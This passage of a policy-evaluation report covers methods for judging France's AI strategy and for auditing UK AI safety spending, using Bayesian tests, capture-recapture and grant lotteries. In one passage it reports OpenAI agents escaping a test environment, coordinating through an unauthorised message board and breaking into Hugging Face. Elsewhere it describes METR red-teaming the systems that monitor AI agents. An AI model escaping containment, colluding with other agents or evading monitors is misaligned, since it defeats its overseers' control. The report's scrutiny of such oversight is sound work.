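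The most interesting evidence for the strategy is the auditors' report that the coordinator met the main founders, often before they had set up their companies or chosen to build them in France. These meetings cost almost nothing, yet they may have achieved more than the grants if they persuaded even two or three founders to choose Paris over London or San Francisco. But founders who had already chosen Paris would have had the same meetings, so the meetings alone don't show that the coordinator changed anyone's decision.

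### The rival explanations

The laboratories have a strong claim. In *Career Paths of Former META FAIR Researchers*, the consultancy Asterès used public profiles to trace 123 researchers and doctoral students from Meta's Paris laboratory. Nine had gone to Mistral and three to Kyutai. Of those who had left the laboratory, 93% stayed in Paris (Asterès, 2025). Two of Mistral's founders had led the development of Meta's LLaMA models, which is much closer to Mistral's work than anything in the strategy's first phase.

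However, the laboratories are not wholly separate from French public policy. Meta and DeepMind came to recruit graduates of French universities, according to the news site Sifted. Those universities and Meta's laboratory predate the strategy, so they do not count in its favour. DeepMind's arrival might, because it came in the year the strategy began.

Private capital and the AI boom explain the timing. Avrin put French AI fundraising at €3.2 billion in 2023, double the previous figure. Germany's Aleph Alpha raised €500 million that November under a different national strategy. French schools and foreign laboratories had trained the people, and ChatGPT brought them investors, which explains most of what happened to Mistral. The case that the strategy made a difference is stronger for smaller firms, which had fewer investors competing to fund them, but nobody has published a timeline for those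 firms.

### Putting numbers on the argument

Evaluators can make such a judgement explicit with Bayes' rule, which shows how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. Barbara Befani recalls in a 2021 report for the Swedish aid-evaluation group EBA that participants in training workshops confused hoop tests with smoking guns, which strengthened the case for using numbers.

posterior = (prior × a) ÷ [prior × a + (1 − prior) × b]

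The prior is the probability of the claim before the evidence, and the posterior is its probability after the evidence. The chance of finding the evidence is *a* if the claim is true and *b* if it is false.

Suppose an evaluator is testing the claim that France would not have had about ten such firms by the end of 2024 without the second phase. The evaluator gives this claim a prior probability of 0.3, then learns that the coordinator met founders early on. If the claim is true, the chance of finding such meetings might be 0.8. If it is false, the chance might still be 0.4, because meeting promising founders is part of a coordinator's job.

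(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 ÷ 0.52 = 0.46

The evidence raises the probability from 30% to 46%, so the claim is still slightly more likely to be false than true. The answer depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 |

A sceptic who starts with a 0.1 probability that the programme was necessary and an official who starts at 0.7 can agree on how strongly the meetings count as evidence and still reach very different conclusions. To bring the sceptic above 0.5, the evidence would have to be more than nine times as likely if the programme was necessary as if it was not.

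The same rule shows why the four kinds of test differ. With a prior of 0.3 and illustrative probabilities:

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Posterior if found | Posterior if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Smoking gun | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

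By this measure the coordinator's meetings are somewhere between a straw in the wind and a hoop test.

Evaluators who add further evidence have to avoid counting the same thing twice. If Bpifrance's investments were also twice as likely with the claim true as with it false, treating them as separate evidence would raise the probability from 46% to 63%. But the meetings and the investments may both reflect officials keeping track of promising founders. In that case, knowing about the meetings makes the investments less surprising, so they should raise the probability by less.

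The same calculation applies to evidence against the claim. Mistral and Poolside both raised money in 2023, before the state had committed any grants. If the chance of that is 0.3 when the programme was necessary and 0.9 when it was not, the 46% falls to 22%, below the starting point. An evaluator who had stopped after the meetings would have reported that the evidence favoured the strategy.

All these probabilities are judgements, and a figure like 22% can look more exact than it is. Stating them is still useful because a ministry that disagrees has to say which number is wrong and why.

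### Qualitative comparative analysis

Process tracing covers one case in depth. Qualitative comparative analysis, which the American sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in the 1980s, covers perhaps ten to fifty cases and asks which combinations of conditions go with the result. The evaluator chooses the cases, the result and a few conditions, then scores each case as having or lacking each condition. Cases with the same scores share a row in a "truth table". In a made-up example, the result is having at least five generative AI firms:

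| Foreign laboratories | Public AI computing | State investment | Countries | Countries with five firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 2 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| No | No | No | 3 | 0 |

The first two rows differ only in state investment and have the same result, so the evaluator drops that condition. The remaining conditions, laboratories and public computing, were enough together, but neither was enough without the other. Finally, the evaluator goes back to the countries and checks that this makes sense.

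Real cases rarely fit a pattern perfectly, so evaluators calculate a combination's consistency, the share of cases with that combination that also have the result. Here, a sixth country with laboratories and computing but few firms would reduce consistency from 100% to 83%. Many evaluators accept anything above about 80%, so one or two countries can decide the finding in a small sample.

The method suits strategies because it allows for measures that work only in combination. But each added condition doubles the number of possible rows. Six conditions give 64 rows, so most would be empty in a study of the EU's 27 members. The results also depend on the cut-off, which here counts a country with four firms as a failure and one with five as a success.

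The method has two further problems when applied to AI strategies. Almost every rich country has a strategy, so having one would appear necessary for success in the same trivial way as an electricity grid. The basic version of the method also ignores dates, so France would score "yes" for public AI computing even though Mistral released its first model before the state paid for the extension of Jean Zay.

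### The dispute over industrial strategy

Some scholars would choose theory-based methods for this kind of policy even if a comparison group existed. Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, argues that states often create new markets, while the usual evaluation methods rest on the assumption that the state only corrects faults in existing ones. The internet, for example, grew out of American military research, but within a few decades unfunded companies were using it as much as funded ones. A comparison of the two groups would have found little effect from one of the most successful public investments.

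Befani, D'Errico and colleagues (2016), in *Clearing the fog*, go further, reporting a "broad consensus" that traditional counterfactual analysis cannot capture the complexity of policy change. There is no such consensus among economists. Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane and Dani Rodrik, in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, accept that older studies, which correlated state support with growth, are not very informative because governments choose which industries to help. But they argue that newer studies give credible estimates by finding cases where the choice had little to do with an industry's prospects.

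Juhász studied Napoleon's blockade of British trade, which happened to protect some French regions from British competition more than others. Mechanised cotton spinning grew faster in the better-protected regions. Lane studied South Korea's drive for heavy industry in the 1970s, which followed American moves to withdraw troops from Asia. The targeted industries grew more than the others and continued to outgrow them after the support ended, and industries that bought from them also gained. Both studies examine new industries taking root, so they are good evidence against the claim that comparisons cannot detect the creation of markets. Lane's study also measures some of the spillovers that a narrow comparison would miss.

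The two historical studies are less help with the French firms. Korea chose its industries partly for military reasons, whereas France added generative AI to its strategy in 2023 because the field was already booming. Comparing generative AI with other fields of AI would therefore wrongly credit the strategy with the boom. The 2021 priorities would be a fairer test because officials set them before ChatGPT, although those priorities favoured fields in which France was already strong. Both studies also follow industries for decades, which is not yet possible for a priority added in 2023.

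The idea of market creation can be tested, however. If the state creates a market, public money or public orders should come before private investment. For Mistral, private investment came first, apart from Bpifrance's minority share of the first round.

### Hindsight, selection and stories that cannot fail

The chain from French policy to French generative AI firms is a reconstruction made in hindsight. The government's 2021 plan did not include generative AI, and neither did the research programme designed at the same time, although officials consulted widely with scientists on it. Research chairs and a supercomputer are useful for almost any kind of AI, so an evaluator could have drawn a similar chain to whichever field had succeeded. The chain is therefore weak evidence that the policy caused the firms' success, even if each link seems plausible.

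The choice of case adds to the problem. The second phase budgeted €221 million for embedded, energy-efficient and trustworthy AI and €136 million for generative AI. The auditors consider the position in embedded AI fragile, so an evaluator who traces only the generative firms has selected the more successful area. Mistral is a biased choice even among those firms, because successful companies leave more interviews and press releases than failed ones. It would be better to draw a few cases by lot from all grant applicants, including firms that have since closed.

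Some causal explanations also fit any result. The auditors credit the strategy when generative AI firms multiply, and conclude that support was too modest when AI spreads too slowly through the rest of the economy. Both may be true, since it takes less money to help ten start-ups than thousands of ordinary firms. But if auditors treat success as evidence that the policy worked and failure as evidence that it needed more money, no outcome could count against the policy.

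The best remedy is to write down the rival explanations and the tests before the results are in. France could do this with Pionniers de l'IA, a €100 million scheme in the strategy's third phase. The state is due to check the first work of one group of winners during 2027, according to France 2030's *28 nouveaux lauréats de l'Appel à projets « Pionniers de l'IA »*. Officials could record now how likely it is that most of the rejected projects will have stopped by the end of that year, say 80% if the grants are necessary and 20% if they are not. If they started with a 30% probability that the grants are necessary, finding that most had stopped would raise it to 63%, and finding that most had carried on would lower it to 10%.

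Officials who write their own tests will be tempted to choose easy ones, such as whether the winners hired staff. A sceptic from outside the ministry should therefore set some of the tests and provide a second set of probabilities. The ministry should publish both in advance, much as forecasters record their predictions.

A causal chain fixed at the start will also become outdated when a technology changes as quickly as AI did after ChatGPT, so officials need to write a new one on the day they change their priorities. In June 2023 that would have taken the French government a few pages. Two of the rival explanations were already visible, because Mistral's founders had come from Meta and DeepMind and an American fund was leading their first funding round that month.

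## Why spending on AI safety is harder to audit

Governments fund AI safety to prevent harm, so a successful programme may leave an auditor with little evidence to examine. Officials can count the papers that follow a research grant, but not the accidents that a programme prevented. Spending on AI safety is still small compared with the billions that governments spend on computing power, but it is growing quickly.

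### What governments are paying for

Britain's figures are the clearest. In October 2025 the science ministry (DSIT, 2025) planned to give the AI Security Institute (AISI) £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, enough to maintain its existing work. A year later the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the new money falls in the same four years, the average rises to £90 million a year.

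AISI tests models from the leading AI companies and studies ways to make them safer. Its work covers cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and systems that act on their own, according to *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd, 2025), a minister's answer to the House of Lords. The institute also gives grants of up to £200,000 per project from a £5 million fund, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. In July 2025, AISI launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million from governments, companies and foundations to make larger grants for research on getting AI systems to do what people intend.

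A second British body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), will receive £220 million in 2026–27 and £1.22 billion over four years across all its research areas. Its Safeguarded AI programme, launched with £59 million, aims to develop mathematical guarantees about how an AI system will behave.

As with the French strategy, the total depends on which measures the auditor counts. The Treasury's 2026 package also includes £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for cyber defence and £70 million for a centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. These measures protect people against AI-assisted attacks, but also against natural epidemics and ordinary hackers. New safety spending is £120 million if the auditor counts only AISI, and £415 million if these measures are added.

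The Government of Canada wants its C$50 million to help the Canadian AI Safety Institute track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate models openly. Other countries have mostly placed their institutes inside larger bodies, which makes the spending harder to isolate. The United States put its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for national security risks, in a federal standards agency. Japan's institute began inside a government IT agency and South Korea's inside a public electronics laboratory. France founded its institute in 2025 to coordinate existing public bodies, with no legal status of its own. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission and also enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, so an auditor would have to divide the office's budget between regulation and research.

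### Who has checked so far

The National Audit Office's *Science and innovation* page lists no recent or planned study of AISI. The institute's director and chief technology officer reviewed its beginnings themselves (Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*). The closest thing to outside scrutiny has come from MPs and journalists. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asks whether the institute is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow. In France, the Cour des comptes counted progress on trustworthy AI among the successes of the national AI strategy's second phase, but it was reviewing the whole strategy and did not audit safety spending separately.

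A government reorganisation will make a later British audit harder. In July 2026 the prime minister moved AISI to the Cabinet Office and divided the science ministry's functions among other departments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). An auditor in 2030 will compare AISI's results with a plan from a ministry that the government has broken up.

The AI Security Institute describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which is a more modest aim than preventing disasters. It is also easier to audit, because an auditor can ask whether ministers learned something they would not otherwise have known and whether they acted on it.

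On 29 November 2026 AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day Burnham quoted the letter to MPs and called for a G20 agreement in 2027.

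The timing suggests that the letter mattered, but the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) weakens the case. Liam Byrne, the MP asking the questions, said that Burnham had already promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 plans, and that a committee report two weeks earlier had set out many of the principles Burnham adopted. The letter may have changed the urgency of Burnham's language, but it cannot have caused the G20 plan, which came first.

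### Ten quiet years

Voters and finance ministries will probably still ask whether the money made a disaster less likely. Suppose that, without a safety programme, the risk of an AI disaster is 1% a year, and that the programme halves it to 0.5%. If the risk is the same every year:

probability of no disaster in n years = (1 − yearly risk)ⁿ

Over ten years this is 0.99¹⁰ = 90% without the programme and 0.995¹⁰ = 95% with it. A quiet decade is the likely result either way, so it tells the auditor almost nothing. An auditor who began with a 50% belief that the programme halves the risk, the alternative being that it does nothing, should end the decade at 51%. Waiting longer helps very slowly:

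| Years without a disaster | Probability if the programme does nothing | Probability if it halves the risk | Belief that it halves the risk, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 51% |
| 50 | 61% | 78% | 56% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 62% |
| 300 | 5% | 22% | 82% |

A disaster would be stronger evidence, but still not decisive. The chance of at least one in ten years is 9.6% without the programme and 4.9% with it, so the auditor's confidence that the programme halved the risk would fall from 50% to 34%. Parliament would probably judge the programme much more harshly, even though a disaster can still happen when the risk has been halved.

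The programme could still be an excellent investment. If a disaster would cost £100 billion, halving a 1% annual risk is worth £500 million a year, more than five times AISI's possible £90 million a year. The institute would pay for itself by cutting the risk from 1% to just 0.91%, but ten years without a disaster would raise an auditor's belief that it had made this cut only from 50% to 50.2%.

All this assumes that the auditor knows what the risk would be without the programme, but nobody does. Some people think the danger was never large. If the true risk is 0.1% a year and the programme has no effect, the probability of a quiet decade is 99%, compared with 95% if the programme halves a 1% annual risk. A quiet decade is therefore slightly stronger evidence that the risk was always small than that the programme reduced it.

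The risk is also unlikely to stay constant. If AI is speeding up its own development, as AISI suggests in its letter, the risk in 2030 could be several times what it was in 2026, so the risk before the programme would be a poor guide to the risk after it.

Smaller harms happen often enough to be counted, and DSIT planned to judge a new law on cyber security partly by the number and cost of future attacks. But the number of attacks depends heavily on the attackers. Ilott and Leung recall a warning from Britain's cyber agency that AI would almost certainly increase both the volume and the impact of attacks. If serious attacks would have risen from 100 to 300 a year, and better defences held them to 200, the count would have doubled even though the defences prevented a third of the attacks. Burnham told MPs in November 2026 that there was evidence AI had assisted an attack on the work and pensions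 ministry the week before. That is evidence of a threat, but it is very little help in judging whether AISI is doing its job.

Even a good estimate for frequent harms may not apply to rare ones. Better passwords, for example, stop a lot of fraud but would not prevent an AI system from helping someone make a pathogen.

### What the companies would have found themselves

In October 2025 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, told parliament that AISI had tested more than 30 models with the voluntary cooperation of their developers. According to Computer Weekly, he said the purpose was to find and fix vulnerabilities before the systems were widely used. But AI companies also test their own models, and thousands of users report problems to them after release.

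Suppose AISI finds 20 flaws in a model and the company fixes them all before release. The company's own testers would have found 12 of them in time, and outside researchers would have found another five within a month of release. AISI then protected users from five flaws for up to a month and from three for longer. The other 12 fixes are deadweight, though an annual report would probably include all 20.

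The share probably varies a lot with the kind of flaw. A company that sells a coding assistant has a strong reason to look for bugs that drive customers away, but less reason to look for dangers that mainly affect other people. It may also lack the classified knowledge of weapons needed to recognise some of those dangers. AISI's work on biological and chemical risks is therefore more likely to be additional than its work on, say, ordinary reliability.

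In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the parliamentary committee on science, asked the government how confident it was that developers test thoroughly enough before release (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The incident suggests that a leading company's precautions can miss serious problems, which leaves more for an outside tester to add, but it does not show that AISI would have caught this one.

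Only the AI companies know what their own tests would have found without AISI. Grant recipients tend to exaggerate what the money achieved, but an AI company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to say that its own tests would have been enough. It may also praise AISI to stay on good terms with an institute that tests its models. Because the bias could go in either direction, an auditor cannot correct the companies' answers by a fixed amount.

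AISI may also change how much the companies test. A company might leave biological risks to the government and cut its own team, so that AISI's tests replace private ones. Or it might hire more testers to avoid embarrassment when AISI looks at its model. The company would then find most of the flaws itself, but only because AISI exists, so counting them as deadweight would understate what the institute achieved.

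The new AI Biosecurity Lab mixes public and private contributions even more closely. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in credits to use their models. These credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and the companies might have given some of them to university laboratories anyway.

### A national budget for a worldwide benefit

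When AISI finds a flaw in an American model, the fix protects users in every country. Britain accounts for about 3% of the world economy, so if the benefits are spread in the same proportion, a fix worth £1 billion worldwide is worth £30 million to Britain. British officials normally count only benefits to the UK, so an institute costing £90 million a year has to produce £3 billion of worldwide benefit a year to break even. In a jobs scheme, economists would count the benefits abroad as leakage, but most of them are what this institute is meant to produce.

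Several governments are also doing the same work. Greenberg reports on the technology news site Digit that Britain leads a ten-member network of public AI institutes, whose other members include the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France and the EU. The network recently changed its name to emphasise the measurement and evaluation of AI.

Suppose each of the ten institutes has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, independently of the others. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%. Without the British institute, AISI, it would be 1 − 0.7⁹ = 96%, so the British auditor credits AISI with about one percentage point. If the other nine auditors do the same for their own institutes, the ten estimates add up to 12 points, although the network as a whole raised the chance from zero to 97%. Each auditor has answered the national question correctly, but if all ten finance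 ministries acted on the answers and closed their institutes, nobody would find the flaw.

The true overlap is probably smaller, because institutes specialise and companies give some of them better access than others. AISI, for example, says it has priority access to the leading models. But the more closely the institutes cooperate, the harder it is to tell which government's money paid for a result.

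### Findings that nobody can publish

AISI can safely publish some of its results. For example, it found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Publishing this finding gives an attacker little new information. It would not be safe to publish a method for getting a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, or a weakness that a company has not yet fixed.

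AISI's published record contains more of its measurements than of the flaws it helped to remove, so an evaluator who judged it by its papers would probably underrate it as a tester. Accepting an uncheckable statement that AISI had secretly prevented several serious incidents might lead the evaluator to overrate it.

British auditors can get further than that. The National Audit Office's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025) describes the office's access rights as unique, so access to the files may not be the main difficulty. But the auditors report to parliament, and most MPs would have to take their conclusion on trust. Anyone can check the €61 million that France paid its AI clusters against the state's accounts, but only a small circle could check a statement that AISI had found four critical flaws, and the institute would help decide what the statement could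 include.

Companies add a second layer of confidentiality, since they can reasonably object to disclosing details of unreleased models. Because they take part voluntarily, AISI could lose their cooperation by publishing results that embarrass them. Parliament also exempted ARIA from freedom of information requests when it created the agency.

### Whether the effect is even positive

A safety programme can do worse than waste money, because some of its work may bring forward the systems it is meant to make safe. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came partly out of safety research and helped turn language models into chatbots that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. An evaluator could use the same papers and products to defend it as progress in making models follow instructions or to blame it for speeding up the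 race between companies.

Governments often want safety spending to increase the use of AI. When ministers announced AISI's grant fund, they said it would strengthen public confidence and lead to wider adoption. The Treasury made a similar argument for its 2026 package. Suppose that safety work halves the chance of harm each time someone uses an AI system, and that the resulting confidence doubles the number of uses. The public then gets twice as much use from AI but faces the same total expected harm, even though the programme has met its aims of safer systems and wider adoption.

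An auditor also has to estimate what AISI's staff would have done if it had not hired them. AISI has more than 100 technical employees, including former senior staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If 60 out of 100 would otherwise have worked on safety at a company or university, the world has gained 40 safety researchers. The 60 may still do more good in government, where they can brief ministers and test several companies' models, but the auditor would have to know what their old teams lost. If 20 of the remaining 40 would have been building more powerful models, the institute also slowed that work slightly. Some people would count that as a benefit, but the ministry for growth would not.

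People in public research bodies also take roles at AI companies. Onwurah noted in her letter that Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what would prevent commercially valuable information from reaching the company. There is no evidence that any such information has reached it. But if publicly funded safety research did help one company improve its products, an audit covering only safety would miss that benefit.

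### How auditors have handled prevention elsewhere

When auditors have examined prevention before, they have usually looked at preparations. Britain's National Cyber Security Programme began in 2016 with a budget of £1.9 billion. According to ITPro's *NAO slams mismanaged national cyber security programme*, the auditors found that the Cabinet Office had set the budget without a business case and so had little idea how much its goals would cost. That is a useful finding about management however many attacks occurred, but it leaves open whether a well-planned programme would have stopped more of them. By December 2025 the National Audit Office was studying Britain's resilience to severe space weather, a danger too rare for anyone to judge the policy by its results.

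Pandemic preparedness is the best case for checking such measures, because a pandemic followed. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, produced by Johns Hopkins University, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Economist Intelligence Unit, scored 195 countries on their laws, laboratories, health systems and plans. The United States came first, Britain second, South Korea ninth and New Zealand 35th. Within two years the United States and Britain had lost far more people to Covid-19, relative to population, than South Korea and New Zealand.

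The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* in 2022 and found no meaningful link between scores of this kind and infection or fatality rates. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. In *BMJ Global Health* in 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues found that higher scores on the index were associated with lower mortality. They used estimates of excess deaths, because some countries had recorded few of their Covid deaths, and adjusted for age, because rich countries have older populations. Several of them worked for an organisation that produces the index, but the adjustments are reasonable. The index seems to have measured something real but was a poor predictor of how rich countries would rank in the pandemic.

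A rehearsal gave Britain a better warning than the index did. In October 2016 officials spent three days on Exercise Cygnus, a simulated influenza pandemic, and concluded that the country's plans and capacity could not cope with a severe one. Three years later the index ranked Britain second in the world. The exercise made people use the plans, whereas the index mostly recorded that they existed. But Cygnus simulated a different disease from Covid-19 and gave officials little practice in mass testing or in closing much of the economy. The government had also not finished acting on its lessons when Covid-19 arrived.

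In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general got mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts (96%). Such tests measure performance without waiting for a real attack, and they provide a baseline for later tests. They do not measure how many attackers the checkpoints deter, which may be most of the checkpoints' value, since would-be hijackers do not normally know the failure rate. The public learned the 2015 figure only because someone leaked it to ABC News.

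## How an audit of AI safety spending could work

AI disasters are too rare for an audit office to observe how much a safety programme reduced their likelihood. An auditor can still estimate what the programme added to the work that is supposed to reduce the risk. AISI, for example, tests models, gives research grants, advises ministers and publishes testing software, and each of these activities needs its own counterfactual. Most of the design below is still a proposal.

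| Work | What the auditor compares it with | Who has tried this |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | The company's own findings, with dates | Apparently nobody |
| Research grants | Near-equal applicants who got no grant | Researchers studying medical, energy and general science grants, but apparently no AI safety funder |
| Advice to ministers | What officials believed beforehand | Apparently no government |
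| Testing software and standards | What the users had before | Apparently nobody |
| Secret results | An outside reader's judgement | METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models |

The ministry has to start keeping records for these comparisons when the programme begins. It would date every finding, keep the applications it rejects and file its officials' forecasts. The audit office can say which records it will want, but if it helps to design the programme, it will later be auditing its own advice. AI companies also have to agree to give auditors access, because they hold half of the evidence on testing. AISI could write this into its agreements with them.

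### Flaws that the company missed

Suppose AISI and an AI company both test a model before release. Each team writes down every flaw it finds, with the date, and gives the list to the auditor before the teams compare notes. AISI finds 40 flaws, the company finds 50, and 25 are on both lists, so AISI has added 15 findings.

The two lists also give a rough idea of how many flaws both teams missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch has marks. Here the company's 50 findings are the marked fish, and 25 of the institute's 40 findings, or 62.5%, are among them. If the two teams searched independently, the company probably found about 62.5% of all the flaws, which puts the total at 80:

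total flaws = institute's findings × company's findings ÷ findings in common = 40 × 50 ÷ 25 = 80

Together the teams found 40 + 50 − 25 = 65 flaws, which leaves about 15 that neither team found. With the usual allowance for chance, that number could be from about 5 to 35.

The estimate fails if both teams search in the same places. Suppose 80 flaws appear in short conversations, which both teams test, and another 120 appear only in tasks that run for days, which neither tests. The two lists would be the same as if those 120 flaws did not exist, so the estimate would still be 80, but the teams would have missed 135 flaws instead of 15.

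Even within one area, both teams may find the easiest flaws. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), warns that testers tend to drift towards familiar or easily exploited flaws, and that rewards for easily identified harms can make this worse. If this raised the overlap from 25 to 35, the estimate would fall to 57, and the teams would seem to have missed only two flaws because they had the same blind spots. The estimate can also be too high. If the institute looks mainly for biological dangers and the company mainly for coding errors, they might have only five findings in common, and the estimate would be 400.

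An auditor can reduce these errors by making a separate estimate for each area that both teams searched, such as biology or cyber attacks, and no estimate for other areas. Each estimate is probably a minimum, because both teams will tend to find the same easy flaws. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), red teams have missed faults in general-purpose models, and some harms appear only once a system is widely used. The figure of 15 additional findings is much more reliable, because it depends only on the two lists.

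The auditor still has to decide when two findings are the same flaw. A trick that works in three wordings could count as one flaw or three, and the field has no agreed rule. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a lack of consensus on the scope, structure and assessment criteria of red teaming. An outside panel could match the lists without knowing which team wrote which entry.

Comparing success rates instead of lists would be worse, because the rate depends on how many times each attack is tried. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when the share of attacks that get past a model's safeguards is a valid measure of its safety. Suppose each attack has a 10% chance of working. A company that tries each attack once will report a success rate of about 10%. An institute that tries each one up to ten times will report about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) for the same model.

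METR has come closest to trying this. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, this time with a colleague from another research group. Both times, the testers found several vulnerabilities that METR describes as novel, which correspond to the 15 in the example. To estimate how many vulnerabilities remained, METR would also need to count the ones it found that the companies already knew about.

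Additional findings help users only if the company acts on them. Suppose it fixes 12 of the 15 before release and decides that the other three are harmless. To estimate how much sooner the 12 fixes came, the auditor can look at similar flaws in earlier models that the institute did not test. If users reported seven in every 12 of those flaws within two months of release, and the other five went unnoticed for much longer, the institute's lasting contribution is five fixes, plus up to two months of protection from seven more flaws. The dates of discovery may also show that some of the 25 shared findings were not deadweight. If the institute reported a flaw in time for the company to fix it before release, and the company's own testers found it three weeks after release, users gained three weeks of protection.

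### Grants and the applicants who missed out

For grants, the auditor can compare applicants just above and just below a cut-off or, better, the winners and losers of a lottery among near-equal applicants. AISI's grant fund can pay for 25 projects of the maximum size. Suppose 150 teams apply. The panel funds the ten best, rejects the 100 weakest and draws lots for 15 grants among the remaining 40. Two years later, 60% of the lottery winners are working on the problem they proposed, compared with 45% of the losers, so the estimated effect of a grant is 15 percentage points.

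With groups this small, the margin of error is about 32 percentage points either way, so an auditor can learn almost nothing from one round. If the institute ran ten rounds under the same rules, with 150 winners and 250 losers in the draws, the margin would fall to about 10 points. Few national funders will run that many rounds before an audit. The institutes in the international network that Britain leads could reach those numbers sooner by using the same rules and definition of success and combining their results.

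The funder would also have to follow up the rejected teams. Much of a researcher's career is public, which makes this easier. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), an outside researcher's evaluation, traced what became of projects supported by a charitable fund for work on AI safety and other long-term risks. It used only public information, because contacting people would have raised the cost significantly. The same search would work for rejected applicants, but their names are usually confidential, so the funder would have to supply them and should ask for permission to do so on the application form.

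The auditor should also survey grant-holders, despite the usual bias in their answers, to find out whether the money changed the size or timing of their projects.

### What AI safety funders have published about themselves

Charities funded much AI safety research before governments did, and they often fund training programmes. One of the best documented is MATS, which places new researchers with experienced mentors. In 2024, 72 former participants in its first four rounds answered a survey, a response rate of 46%. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78% of them were working on AI alignment. The share among all participants in those rounds could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who did not reply were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were.

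None of these figures is an estimate of MATS's effect, since many participants would have entered the field anyway. MATS asked the 63 participants in its winter 2023–24 round what they would otherwise have done that winter, which is the right question, although they could choose several answers. In the alumni survey, one person wrote that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS", referring to a group that tests AI models for deception. The reply about Timaeus, another research group, began "Very hard to say". That uncertainty is probably more typical of founders.

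A 2025 survey of MATS alumni had 123 respondents. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply and that the results are best read as an upper limit on its impact. In the survey, 32 respondents said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, while a stronger CV, professional connections and a mentor's reference got 75 mentions in total. These three benefits help a person get a job, possibly one that another good candidate would otherwise have had.

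That makes the counterfactual a matter of two people instead of one. Suppose 60% of the participants who found jobs in AI safety would not have got them without the programme, and in half of those cases the employer would have hired someone equally good. Then only 30% of the jobs are a gain to the field:

0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that very selective hiring was keeping promising candidates out of the field. If so, many jobs have a good second candidate, but a very selective employer may leave a post empty instead of hiring that person. An auditor could settle this by asking managers, at the time of each hire, what they would have done if the person they hired had not applied.

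Funders have published less about what their grants achieved. A staff member at Coefficient Giving, a large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the funder's surveys and many conversations suggest "large and predictable effects" from past spending of this kind. That may well be true, since some of the people it asked now hold important posts, but a funder that surveys people in the field about its own grants will hear mostly from those who stayed.

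No AI safety training programme seems to have published a comparison with its rejected applicants, though the data for one exist. About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 round, roughly 600 reached the last stage, and about 120 got offers. The roughly 480 who reached the last stage without getting an offer would make a good comparison group. Each mentor ranked the applicants to their own project and took only one or two, so an evaluator would have to compare each mentor's lowest-ranked accepted applicant with the highest-ranked rejected one, then combine the results. That would show the programme's effect on borderline applicants, but not on the best few, who may account for most of its value and are also the most likely to have succeeded without it.

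### Forecasts written down in advance

For AISI's advice to ministers, a record of what officials believed beforehand can serve as the counterfactual. Suppose AISI is about to brief some officials on how quickly freely downloadable models are catching up with the leading ones. Before the briefing, each official writes down the probability of several events that will happen or not within a year. After it, they do the same again. When the year is over, the auditor scores both sets of answers:

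score = (probability − outcome)²

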